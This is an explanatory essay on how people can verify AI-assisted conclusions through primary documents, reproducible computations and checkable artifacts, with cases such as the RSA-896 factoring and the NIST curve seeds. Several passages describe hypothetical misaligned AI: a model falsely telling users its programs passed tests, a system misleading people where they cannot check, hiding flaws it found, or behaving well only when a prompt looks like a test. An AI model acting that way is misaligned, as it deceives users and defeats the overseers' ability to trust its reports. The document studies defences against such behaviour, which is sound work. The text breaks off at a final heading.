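# Anchoring AI-assisted public conclusions in evidence people can check

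## The circularity problem and the proposed way out

Anchoring means accepting an AI-assisted conclusion only as far as it rests on evidence that people can check for themselves, such as a law they can read or a calculation they can rerun. The aim is to use AI systems to settle questions of fact without having to trust them. The term is unrelated to anchoring in psychology, which is a bias in estimating numbers. The idea comes from research on how AI might help or harm a society's ability to work out what is true, a field its researchers call "AI for epistemics".

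In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that AI wrote about 9 percent of US news articles in whole or in part, and they expect AI systems to take on more of the work of journalists, forecasters and scientists. People will also ask these systems about AI itself, including whether it is safe to rely on. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, may appear to be aligned. Its answers could mislead the people trying to find out whether it is misaligned.

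### Why asking an AI is circular

The circularity problem is that people must trust an AI before they can use it to judge whether AI deserves trust. Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot whether chatbots are trustworthy. An honest system might answer that they mostly are, with some caveats, but a dishonest one could give the same answer. The answer is therefore useful only to someone who already trusts the system.

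Thomas Reid described this difficulty in the eighteenth century. He compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Circularity*). The philosopher William Alston gave the problem its modern name, epistemic circularity. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asked what could justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable. The natural method is to check the source's track record by collecting many beliefs from it and counting how many are true, but the only way to check beliefs based on eyesight is to look again.

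In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver called Roxanne reads her petrol gauge, believes that the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and notes that the gauge and tank agree. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is accurate, though she has never looked in the tank. Asking an AI to grade its own past answers is circular in the same way.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with her reasoning. Alston thought that this kind of circularity does not by itself disqualify an argument, since a source that really is reliable can supply true premises about itself. He also recognized that this defense proves little, because a believer in crystal balls could say the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further problems that apply well to AI. A circular argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts the source, since that person doubts the premises too. It also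 cannot restore confidence once there is a specific reason for doubt, such as the discovery that a model misreported its own results.

In one respect, AI is easier to test than eyesight. Nobody can test perception and memory without relying on them at some point, but a chatbot's user can check its answers without AI by opening an archive or doing a sum, just as Roxanne could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. The process is circular only if every check relies on an AI.

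AI is also a harder case than the gauge because an AI system might have something to gain from a false answer. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that misaligned systems would mislead people specifically where people cannot check the answers. If so, a good score on the checkable questions would be weak evidence that a system's other answers were accurate.

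### Why a second AI may not help

Asking a different AI is an obvious but partial remedy. Agreement between two systems is some evidence that a conclusion is right, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Across the paper's datasets, models from the same company or with the same base architecture tended to match more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model graded others, it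 overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

The problem persists in newer systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, together they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same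 error at 7.7 times the rate that independence would predict. With error rates near 8 percent, when one of them is wrong, another is wrong as well roughly six times in ten. Choosing a different provider made little difference, since frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

Inspecting the models' internal activity does not make their errors independent either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, on 15 open models. Pairs of probes wrongly agreed on 9.1 percent of false claims, compared with 13.3 percent for the models' own outputs. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs.

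A second opinion can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across different models could identify correct reasoning better than a specially trained grader. It also examined six questions on which all four of its models gave the same wrong answer. Four were genuine errors, and each came from a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. In one physics problem about a particle accelerator, all four set up the count of revolutions in the same way and got 2,500 instead of the correct 3,536, and a fifth model with the same training might well have made the same mistake.

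Those are honest mistakes. It is harder to measure whether systems could also share bad aims, but they might pick them up from training data, since developers sometimes train models on text that other models wrote. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told one model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase text on other subjects, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A person reading the training text would have noticed nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is and ties it to LoRA, a training technique that adjusts a small set of added weights. The effect may therefore be narrow, but it is still a reason to discount one model's endorsement of another when the two have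 a common ancestry.

### Where the proposal came from

Another response is to rely less on the AI's honesty. In a list of possible projects on AI and public knowledge, Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on the social effects of AI, proposed that a model give a long written justification with each answer. If the justification was solid enough, it would matter less why the model had written it. Ideally, a reader could check each step separately and the conclusion would follow from the steps, though Finnveden acknowledged that this might be infeasible. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden suggested that people could become more sceptical of unsupported AI statements while still accepting those that rest on an argument broken into parts, some of which someone has checked.

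Finnveden credits many of these ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, who illustrated the circularity problem in a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his example, someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI consults ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, and gets a recommendation very favourable to OpenAI. That person then needs a reason to believe it. Shulman thought societies would need to work hard on their ability to "trust, verify, and test" AI advice, and that this ability would have to grow faster than AI-made propaganda. He was somewhat encouraged by journalism, where even disreputable outlets seldom invent a source outright because they would be caught too easily.

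By 2026 the worry had shifted from the answers AI systems give to the tools people build for judging those answers. AI systems do more and more of the work of developing these tools, but Forethought pointed out that somebody still has to decide whether a tool is any good. As the rest of the work speeds up, human judgement becomes relatively slow, so developers may let AI systems supply the judgements. This starts a regress, because the tool depends on the AI that graded it, and that AI's judgement needs checking too. Small early errors might shrink or compound. Forethought's suggestions include open tools with an audit trail that outsiders can inspect, though it concedes that it has no clear picture of a full solution.

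Anchoring stops the regress at things people can see for themselves. It splits the conclusion into separate claims and attaches a piece of evidence to each, which people then check. A claim can be accepted if its evidence holds up, but it counts as unsupported if it has no evidence or if only the AI can confirm the evidence, however well the claim reads.

### Three kinds of anchor

Suppose a public panel wants to know whether a widely used AI model is honest about its own work. With the help of an AI system, the panel writes a report of 40 sourced claims and concludes that the model tells users that its programs passed their tests when they failed. Nobody on the panel can be sure that the AI system that helped with the report is honest either.

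Some of the panel's claims rest on documents that the model's developer has published. These are primary documents, meaning original records rather than accounts of them. Other examples are laws, datasets, company filings, transcripts and scientific papers. If the panel claims that the developer promised to report test results accurately, a reader can open the document and look for the promise. A reader who relied on an AI's summary of the document would again have to trust the AI. The document shows what the developer stated, but the statement may be false.

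Other claims rest on a test script that gives the model programming tasks, runs the tests, and counts how often the model's account differs from the actual result. This is a reproducible computation because the panel has published the script and its data, so others can run the analysis and compare their results with the published output.

The panel has also published a single prompt that triggers the behaviour. The prompt is a verifiable artifact, something people can inspect to settle a claim. For example, anyone who doubts that 8,051 has factors other than itself and 1 can multiply 83 by 97. Similarly, an input that crashes a program proves that the program can crash, no matter who found the input or what their motives were. The panel's prompt settles a modest claim, that the model can misreport a failure. Readers can check this by entering the prompt and comparing the test log with what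 the model wrote.

All three kinds of anchor are attractive because checking a piece of evidence takes less effort than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but confirming the factors takes one multiplication. Similarly, the panel's AI system might have tried thousands of prompts before one worked, but a reader needs to try only that one.

### Three questions for the checker

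A reader checking the panel's report has to answer three questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

A person can usually find out whether the evidence is real by looking for the original. The cited document might not exist, or the copy in the report might differ from the one the developer published.

The developer's document might be genuine and still not support the panel's claim. For example, it might describe misreported tests in an early version of the model, while the claim is about the version now on sale. Checking this requires reading the passage with some understanding of the subject.

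All 40 claims could be true and the conclusion could still be too strong. The prompt shows that the model can misreport a failure, but not how often it does. The script shows how often, but only for the tasks it includes. Whoever selected the 40 claims, whether a person or an AI, also decided what to leave out, and a reader who checks each claim will not see the ones left out.

Anchoring reduces reliance on the AI most when people check whether evidence is real, and least when they judge what it all adds up to. Marchal and colleagues address that judgment. They argue that, besides making claims people can trace to a source, an AI system should be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, what criteria it used to vet its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold. They acknowledge that the reasoning today's models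 write out can be a plausible story for an answer already fixed. Such an account therefore helps most where it commits the AI to something people can test. If the panel's report included the condition that its conclusion fails if the script finds no mismatches in the current version of the model, a sceptic could test the conclusion by running the script on that version.

Few readers will run the check themselves. Marchal and colleagues start from the philosopher John Hardwig's observation that no one has the time or ability to master every subject and everyone depends on the word of others. A few people would therefore do the checking and the rest would rely on them, and opinions differ on how much the proposal can then deliver. One view is that evidence should be judged by inspecting it, whoever produced it, as a certificate is in computer science. Sceptics hold that checking real-world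 evidence often takes as much work as finding it, so the gap in effort between the two disappears where people need it most. Others propose that people judge small steps in an argument and AI systems check the rest. Still others would trust institutions, track records and competition between AI systems, because they think the public will end up relying on these anyway.

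## The case for judging the evidence and ignoring its source

A speaker's motives matter much less when the speaker provides evidence that could not exist if the claim were false than when people have only the speaker's word for it. On the most optimistic view of anchoring, evidence can be good enough to make an AI system's aims irrelevant, so people could learn facts even from a system they suspect is misaligned.

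Probability theory gives an exact version of this argument. How far evidence should move someone toward a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A chatbot's answer about whether chatbots are trustworthy has a ratio close to 1, so it should change little. A pair of smaller factors of 8,051 is much stronger evidence for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. If the claim were false, no such pair would exist, so the denominator is zero and the claim is certain, regardless of whether the finder is trustworthy.

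### Answers that come with a certificate

Suppose a host wants to seat 100 guests at three tables so that no two guests who dislike each other share a table. There are 3¹⁰⁰ possible seatings, a number with 48 digits, and for some guest lists, every known method of finding one that works may take too long to be practical. But checking a finished plan takes only one pass through the list of dislikes. Computer scientists call a plan that works a certificate, meaning a short piece of evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search.

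A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if there is a checking procedure *V* that takes a case *x* and a proposed certificate *w* and meets the following conditions. If the answer for *x* is yes, *V* accepts at least one *w*, and if the answer is no, *V* rejects every *w*. The length of *w* and the running time of *V* must stay below some fixed power of the length of *x*, which keeps the check practical as cases get larger.

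*V* rejects every certificate for a false claim, including any devised by an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of *V*, so a liar gains nothing. If no seating works, *V* will reject every plan. A dishonest system can still submit a valid plan, which helps the host, or submit nothing, which leaves the host no worse informed.

The guarantee applies only when the system finds a seating that works. If it reports that none exists, the host has no short proof to check, and nobody knows a general way to provide one. Most computer scientists expect that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. This open question is known as P versus NP.

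With two tables instead of three, both answers have certificates. Either a seating plan exists, or the guest list contains a ring of dislikes with an odd number of guests, such as five who each dislike the next, with the fifth disliking the first. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. A program that outputs the plan or the ring along with its answer is called a certifying algorithm.

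Programmers use certifying algorithms mainly to guard against bugs. A fast program may be too complicated for anyone to be sure it is correct, but a separate program that checks its certificates can be short enough to read. The checker also guards against deceit, because it rejects a false certificate whether it came from a mistake or a lie. Users still have to trust the checker, as they do with machine-checked proofs in mathematics.

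### Factoring a 270-digit number

RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two prime numbers. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of an encryption company, issued it as a public challenge in 2001. Anyone can use such a product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the two primes, so the security of RSA encryption depends on how hard those primes are to find. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported factoring the number on 19 September 2026 with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, where Weis works. The post contains little more than the number and its two 135-digit factors.

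Trying one divisor after another would never get that far. The best known methods look for a difference of two squares. Since 8,051 equals 90² − 7², it also equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. For a large number, the software looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of that number, which requires collecting and combining a huge quantity of partial results. Eisele writes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips working day and night. The chips would otherwise have been idle, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

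A reader can check the result by multiplying the factors. The method taught in school takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications (135 × 135), which a computer finishes in well under a thousandth of a second. Even if the check took a full thousandth of a second, the search would have used nearly a trillion times as much machine time.

A reader with a pocket calculator can do part of the check. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. This partial check catches accidental errors better than fraud, because a liar could easily invent two numbers with suitable endings. Ruling out invented factors requires multiplying the full numbers. It also matters that RSA Laboratories chose the number 25 years earlier, since anyone can multiply two large primes and then claim to have factored the product.

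The factors of RSA-896 do not show how Weis found them. Eric Lu set an earlier record on 3 September by factoring another challenge number, RSA-260, and credited "good old pencil and paper" in a post that spread widely. Hall questioned that story in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, but by 4 September Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, had recorded the larger factor on PrimePages, a reference site for prime numbers. Lu's factors are right whether or not he was joking. Anyone can also confirm the factors of RSA-896, but the claim that Claude helped find them rests on the word of Weis, whose employer sells Claude.

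### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to create and check digital signatures. One constant in each equation comes from running a 160-bit string, called a seed, through a scrambling function called a hash. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) without explanation. Some people feared that the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew. They had some reason to, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

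The accepted, more innocent story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had hashed some English sentences in 1997 and then forgotten them, as the cryptography engineer Valsorda recounts in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). In one version, the lost message was "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." In 2023 Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the sentences.

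In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentences, and Claude solved it in under 30 minutes (Faridi, *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, 2026). The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had started from the computer's clock.

Valsorda could check this without taking Anthropic's word for it. Valsorda wrote a new program to run the procedure, which starts drand48 with a particular second in time, draws 20 bytes, tests whether they give a valid curve, and draws 20 more. When started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the program reaches the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, on the 1,842nd draw. A single starting time in May 1997 accounts for three other published curves.

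Coincidence cannot explain the matches. The generator has only 48 bits of internal memory, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte strings. The probability that a seed from an unrelated source would be among them is at most 2⁻¹¹², less than one in a billion trillion trillion, and the coincidence would have to happen for every curve. If Claude had been wrong, or had made the answer up, Valsorda's program would have printed the wrong seeds.

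Deciding whether the NSA could still have planted a weakness takes an argument as well as a rerun. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency had been free to choose any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had about a billion options (2³⁰). The researchers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to exploit 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the new findings rule out their technique. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the published list contains, and nobody has found the rule that removed the rest. The allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover that gap generously.

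The team claimed the prize early on 15 October, and Valsorda published the confirmation the next day. Writing and running the new program to check the answer may well have taken longer than the half hour Claude took to find it. The answer is convincing because the check ran without Claude. That check was enough to overturn the recollection attributed to a well-placed human witness, even though the answer came from an AI model whose maker stood to gain from the publicity.

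### Ciphers with readable answers

People can also check the solution to a cipher by reading the decoded message, though this test is less rigid. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published an encrypted message, and in 1994 a project with more than 600 volunteers finished decoding it: "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage." The sentence is absurd but clearly English, and a wrong key would almost certainly have produced gibberish.

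Someone trying to decipher an old letter, with or without an AI system, looks for a key, the rule that turns the symbols back into words. Anyone who knows the language can then apply the key to the original and see whether the result makes sense.

How much that proves depends on the length of the text, a relationship the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or 88 bits. English is predictable enough that each letter of a message supplies about 3.2 bits of evidence against wrong keys. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters, and beyond that length usually only one key produces sensible English. Many historical ciphers also assign numbers to whole words and names, so their keys are larger and require more text to identify.

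A readable result proves little if the decoder can adjust the rules along the way. In 1921 the philosopher William Newbold announced a reading of the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script. Ten years later the scholar John Manly showed that Newbold's method left enough choice to extract almost any message. An AI model that can write fluently in the style of any period could easily produce such false readings. Requiring one fixed key that decodes the whole text guards against this.

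### What makes an anchor strong

These answers need so little trust for four reasons. First, the claim was precise. Second, other people had published the targets for the factors and the seeds years before, so no finder could adjust the question to fit the answer. Third, other people could check the answers without relying on the finder, since Valsorda wrote a separate program and any computer can multiply. Fourth, a false answer would have failed visibly by producing the wrong product or the wrong seeds, though a false solution to a cipher fails visibly only when the text is long and the key is fixed.

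Finally, one check could serve everyone. Most people will never multiply the factors of RSA-896, but anyone who found an error could publish the correct product, and others could confirm it without trusting the critic. A reader who does no arithmetic therefore relies on the fairly modest assumption that at least one competent person has checked the multiplication and would have reported an error.

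The prompt in the panel's report does well on the first three conditions if the panel is careful. The panel should name the model's version and settings, and claim that under these conditions the model sometimes reports that a program passed its tests when it failed them. A reader can check this without relying on the AI system that helped the panel, by entering the prompt, running the tests on another machine, and comparing the results with the model's report.

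Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, which complicates the comparison. If the model misreports a failure in 30 percent of runs, a reader who tries the prompt once will probably see nothing wrong. In ten tries, the chance of never seeing the error falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The panel should therefore publish the rate it observed and the number of runs, so that readers don't mistake one accurate answer for a refutation.

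The prompt is weakest on the last condition. The factors of RSA-896 will always be correct, but the developer may change or withdraw the model next month. The panel could ask several outside groups to run the prompt and keep the logs while the model is available, but later readers would have to trust those groups.

A successful rerun shows that the behaviour occurs, but not why. The model may have misread the test log or lost track of it in a long session. Its training may have rewarded claims of success, or it may be concealing the failure deliberately. Each explanation predicts the same mismatch between the log and the report, so the mismatch gives little reason to favour one over another.

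No single prompt could show that the model never misreports. The panel would have nothing short to inspect, like the host who is told that no seating works. Strong anchors of this kind can prove an AI system unreliable much more easily than they can prove it reliable.

### Asking only for checkable answers

Many questions have no certificate, but supporters of the optimistic view reply that people choose what to ask. A person or organisation supervising an AI system it does not trust can request only answers that are easy to check and discard everything else. Most claims can be hard to verify, as long as enough useful ones are easy.

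The overseer can also replace some hard questions with a search for a counterexample. An AI's assurance that a program is secure is hard to check, so the overseer can ask instead for an input that crashes the program, which anyone can check. Similarly, it can ask for a developer's promise and a later document that contradicts it, rather than for a verdict on whether the developer has kept its promises.

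A misaligned system would keep some influence even if people judged only its evidence. It could find an input that crashes a program and not mention it, so the overseer should not take its silence as evidence that no such input exists. Planting known flaws and seeing whether the system reports them would help, unless it can tell the planted flaws from the real ones. A system can also choose among correct answers. The number RSA-896 has only one pair of prime factors, so the system has no choice there, but a guest list may allow thousands of seatings, and the system could pick the one that suits its own ends. If the answer is a program, running it could do damage before anyone learns whether it is correct, so the overseer would want to run it on an isolated machine.

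The main drawback of this caution is that the overseer turns down help. A legislator deciding how to regulate an AI company can ask for contradictions in the company's filings, but no checkable proof will settle which policy is best. The optimistic case therefore depends on how many important questions people can put in a checkable form. It also assumes that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputes.

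## The case that checking is often no cheaper than finding

Wentworth's objection starts with the definition of NP, the class of problems for which each "yes" answer has a certificate that someone can check quickly. People who know the class often conclude that checking an answer generally takes less work than finding one, but that conclusion covers only problems for which checking is already easy. We can't tell from the definition how many of the questions people care about are like that, and Wentworth thinks most are not.

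Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a computer program eventually halts or runs forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one that prints "hello" and ends will do. Checking whether someone else's program halts can be much harder. Suppose the program goes through the even numbers above 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether it ever halts means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to do in more than 250 years.

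Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's answer. If H's answer is that D will halt, D runs forever, and if H's answer is that D will run forever, D halts. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. There is therefore no general procedure for checking whether a program halts, even though anyone can write the program.

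The two tasks are not quite comparable, though, because the writer can pick an easy program while the checker must handle any program it is given. The comparison is fairer if the writer must also supply evidence. *The Halting Problem is a terrible example of NP-Harder* (Computer Things, 2025) explains that the claim that a program halts has a certificate, which is the number of steps it takes. A checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. Halting is still not in NP, because a short program can run for an astronomically long time before it halts.

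RSA-896 shows that checking can depend heavily on the evidence supplied. RSA Laboratories made the number in a moment, but nobody else had a practical way to confirm that it had exactly two prime factors until Weis published them.

### Flaws that buyers and managers miss

Wentworth also makes a broader claim about everyday products in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 post about a disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth considers household objects such as a keyboard, fridge and water bottle, and expects that a close study of almost any of them would reveal flaws well worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

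The two researchers have argued about one such product, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot indoor air out of the window, and warm outside air leaks in to replace it. A buyer who tries the machine in a shop feels only the cold air from the front.

Managers have the same trouble when they delegate work they do not understand. Wentworth expects it to happen again if people hand AI safety research to AI systems, because the people in charge would not know what to look for and would miss what was wrong with the results.

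In the discussion below the post, Wentworth gives further examples:

- Someone shopping for a fridge cannot write down a test that only the best fridge for their long-term values would pass.
- One of 100 workers on an expensive, one-off product does a careful job, but the product fails. Finding out whose part was at fault would be a large project in itself.
- Someone who reads a single biology paper can look for clumsily invented data or suspicious statistics, but cannot reliably tell from that paper alone whether the result is right.
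- A customer who buys software from a contractor could in principle use a tool that proves the code does what the customer wants. Telling the tool exactly what that is can take as much work as writing the code.

One commenter pointed out that more computing power would not help the fridge buyer, who cannot say precisely what to compute. The worker and the reader of the paper have clear questions but lack the information to answer them.

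### Sending back what is unclear

Christiano's case relies more on examples from ordinary work than on complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful without being able to write it.

Christiano responds to the halting example with an analogy to a pile of sand. Anyone asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. A checker who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments, and some philosophy about what "tall" means, to decide whether it qualifies. But the checker can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts, and got one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can ask for a different program.

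Anchoring already works this way, since a claim counts as unsupported until someone can confirm the evidence. As a result, people reject some good answers. Another researcher in the debate thought this was acceptable, because an AI system can produce more answers with some extra computing time, whereas accepting a bad one could do real harm.

Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for a pile that seems plainly tall but isn't, rather than a borderline one, and the checker would see no reason to send it back. Wentworth has also argued that only a small fraction of the possible ten-page plans for making AI safe that are convincing are also sound, so a search for convincing plans will mostly find unsound ones.

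Christiano objected that the same argument would also count against plans written by people, and that it gives the same result however good the evaluators are. Christiano thinks whether delegation works depends on the evaluators' skill, and that each improvement in it helps. Fooling evaluators is easier than doing good work if they have only a short time, but good work soon becomes the easier way to pass if they have longer and informed critics point out the flaws. Critics who halve the share of bad plans that pass, without rejecting more good ones, double the odds that an accepted plan is good.

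Wentworth thinks human authors still have an advantage over any evaluator, because they know how they arrived at their own plan and can trust the process as well as the result. A person reading an AI's plan sees only the result, perhaps with an account of the reasoning that the AI could have made up.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how thorough a check has to be. Wentworth thinks peer review looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He argued that if missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that under the same threat nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That standard may be enough if the risk of getting caught deters the system, but it is less reassuring when a single undetected falsehood could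 decide a policy.

Christiano and Wentworth used software security as a test case. A defender has to search a whole program for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere in it. Christiano argued that once someone reports a specific flaw, confirming it is usually easy. Christiano asked for a counterexample and had looked for one in the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, but laypeople could recognise those tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common, and cited unreliable juries as evidence that ordinary people often cannot tell which lawyer's argument is sound. The contest is better evidence than the juries, which may go wrong for other reasons, but its entries are short programs written by people.

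### "Easier" is not the same as "easy"

A commenter on the 2024 post answered much of the argument about household goods by pointing out that hidden flaws in a fridge show only that checking is not easy. To show that checking is no easier than finding, Wentworth would have to argue that building a better fridge from scratch takes less effort than noticing what is wrong with an existing one.

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared discovering true statements about what a program does with checking statements that someone else supplies. They gave a precise sense in which discovery is harder. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to other questions about what programs do, and they also proved a version of it that limits checking as well as discovery.

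The commenter's reply is a good defence of delegation when the alternative is doing the work oneself. It is a weaker defence of anchoring, because a legislator or voter would not have done the research anyway. They need someone to be able to finish the check before the vote. A check that takes a year is too slow for that, even if finding the answer took ten.

Wentworth is therefore right that we cannot use NP to tell whether a particular public question is easy to check. Christiano is also right that people can refuse whatever they cannot follow, and that better evaluation makes delegation safer even if that evaluation is imperfect. But refusing works only if people notice that they do not understand, and a skilled deceiver would try to keep them from noticing.

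### Claims of existence and claims of absence

Confirming a reported security flaw is much easier than confirming that a program has none. Even if developers fix every flaw that an AI system reports, others may remain.

One suitable transcript can prove that a model sometimes deceives its users. The claim that it never does covers every conversation the model could have, so one transcript can refute that claim but no transcript can prove it.

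Suppose the panel from the earlier example fixes the model's version, settings and random choices, and has a mechanical test for a false report. The claim that some prompt of 1,000 words makes the model misreport its results is then in the complexity class NP, with the prompt as the certificate. The second kind of claim, that no such prompt exists, is in co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a certificate. Here a "no" means that a bad prompt exists, and that prompt is the certificate. Most computer scientists expect NP and co-NP to differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, some true claims of absence have no short proof.

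The panel also cannot try every prompt. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 words. If the panel instead tests a random sample of 10,000 prompts and finds no false reports, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate of false reports is below about 0.03 percent. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million tasks a day could still make up to 30,000 false reports daily. The estimate also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and a misaligned system might behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test.

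A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, and engineers have proved that some programs are free of certain faults. But a proof that a model never deceives anyone would need an exact definition of deception, and the panel cannot give one, just as the customer cannot tell the tool what the software should do.

A panel that accepted only the strongest anchors would therefore publish some well-supported accusations but almost no findings that a model is honest, even if most models were. Its accusations could also mislead people who are choosing between models. Two models may each have a prompt that makes them misreport, even if one misreports a hundred times as often as the other, so buyers need rates as well as examples.

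Many ordinary claims include an easily overlooked claim of absence, for example that a drug has no serious side effects, that a company has no undisclosed debts, or that a report omits no important contrary evidence. People support such claims by describing how thoroughly someone searched, so readers have to judge the search as well as its result.

Questions about plans can be even harder. Whether a first step is safe may depend on how others would react and what the planner would do next, as in a game of chess. A complete written justification would need an answer to every possible reaction, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Interactive methods, in which a person questions AI systems instead of reading a finished proof, may extend what people can check.

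### Questions with no agreed answer

For some questions, no independent signal shows what the right answer is. Forethought calls this the problem of ground truth. Programmers have plenty of ground truth because they can run the code and see whether it works, and Forethought thinks this is part of the reason AI systems became so good at programming.

Forecasts fall in between. A forecast about next month's inflation can be checked next month, but if the forecaster gave it a 70 percent chance of being right, one result is weak evidence of their accuracy. It takes roughly a hundred such forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose 70 percent predictions come true 70 percent of the time from one whose 70 percent predictions come true only 60 percent of the time. Developers can speed this up by training a model only on text from before a certain date, then asking it about later events whose outcomes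 they already know. They cannot do this for a forecast about 2100, which has a definite right answer that nobody will learn in time to judge the forecaster.

Claims about causes are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If the panel suspects that its model misreports failures because training rewarded claims of success, a good test would be to retrain the model without that reward. Only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power to do that. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence, such as differences between earlier versions of the model.

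Concepts are the hardest of the three. The panel asked whether the model is honest, which depends partly on whether a careless false report counts as dishonest. An explanation of the concept can feel satisfying without being right, and Forethought warns that people are bad at telling the difference at the time. If developers train a system on answers that people find helpful, they may teach it to persuade instead of clarify. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

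Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing, even if the system behind the tool has no hostile aim. As an extreme example, Forethought imagines people following advice that seemed sound and handing over the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreating minds that are.

Forethought also expects most tools to become fairly useful before this problem limits them, because today's models generally make sensible judgements. The danger grows when developers push a tool far beyond what people can assess. Anchoring can still narrow such a dispute. For example, the panel could publish its definition of honesty, along with the results under a stricter and a looser definition. Readers could then see how much the verdict depends on the definition.

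### The CRISPR-like enzyme

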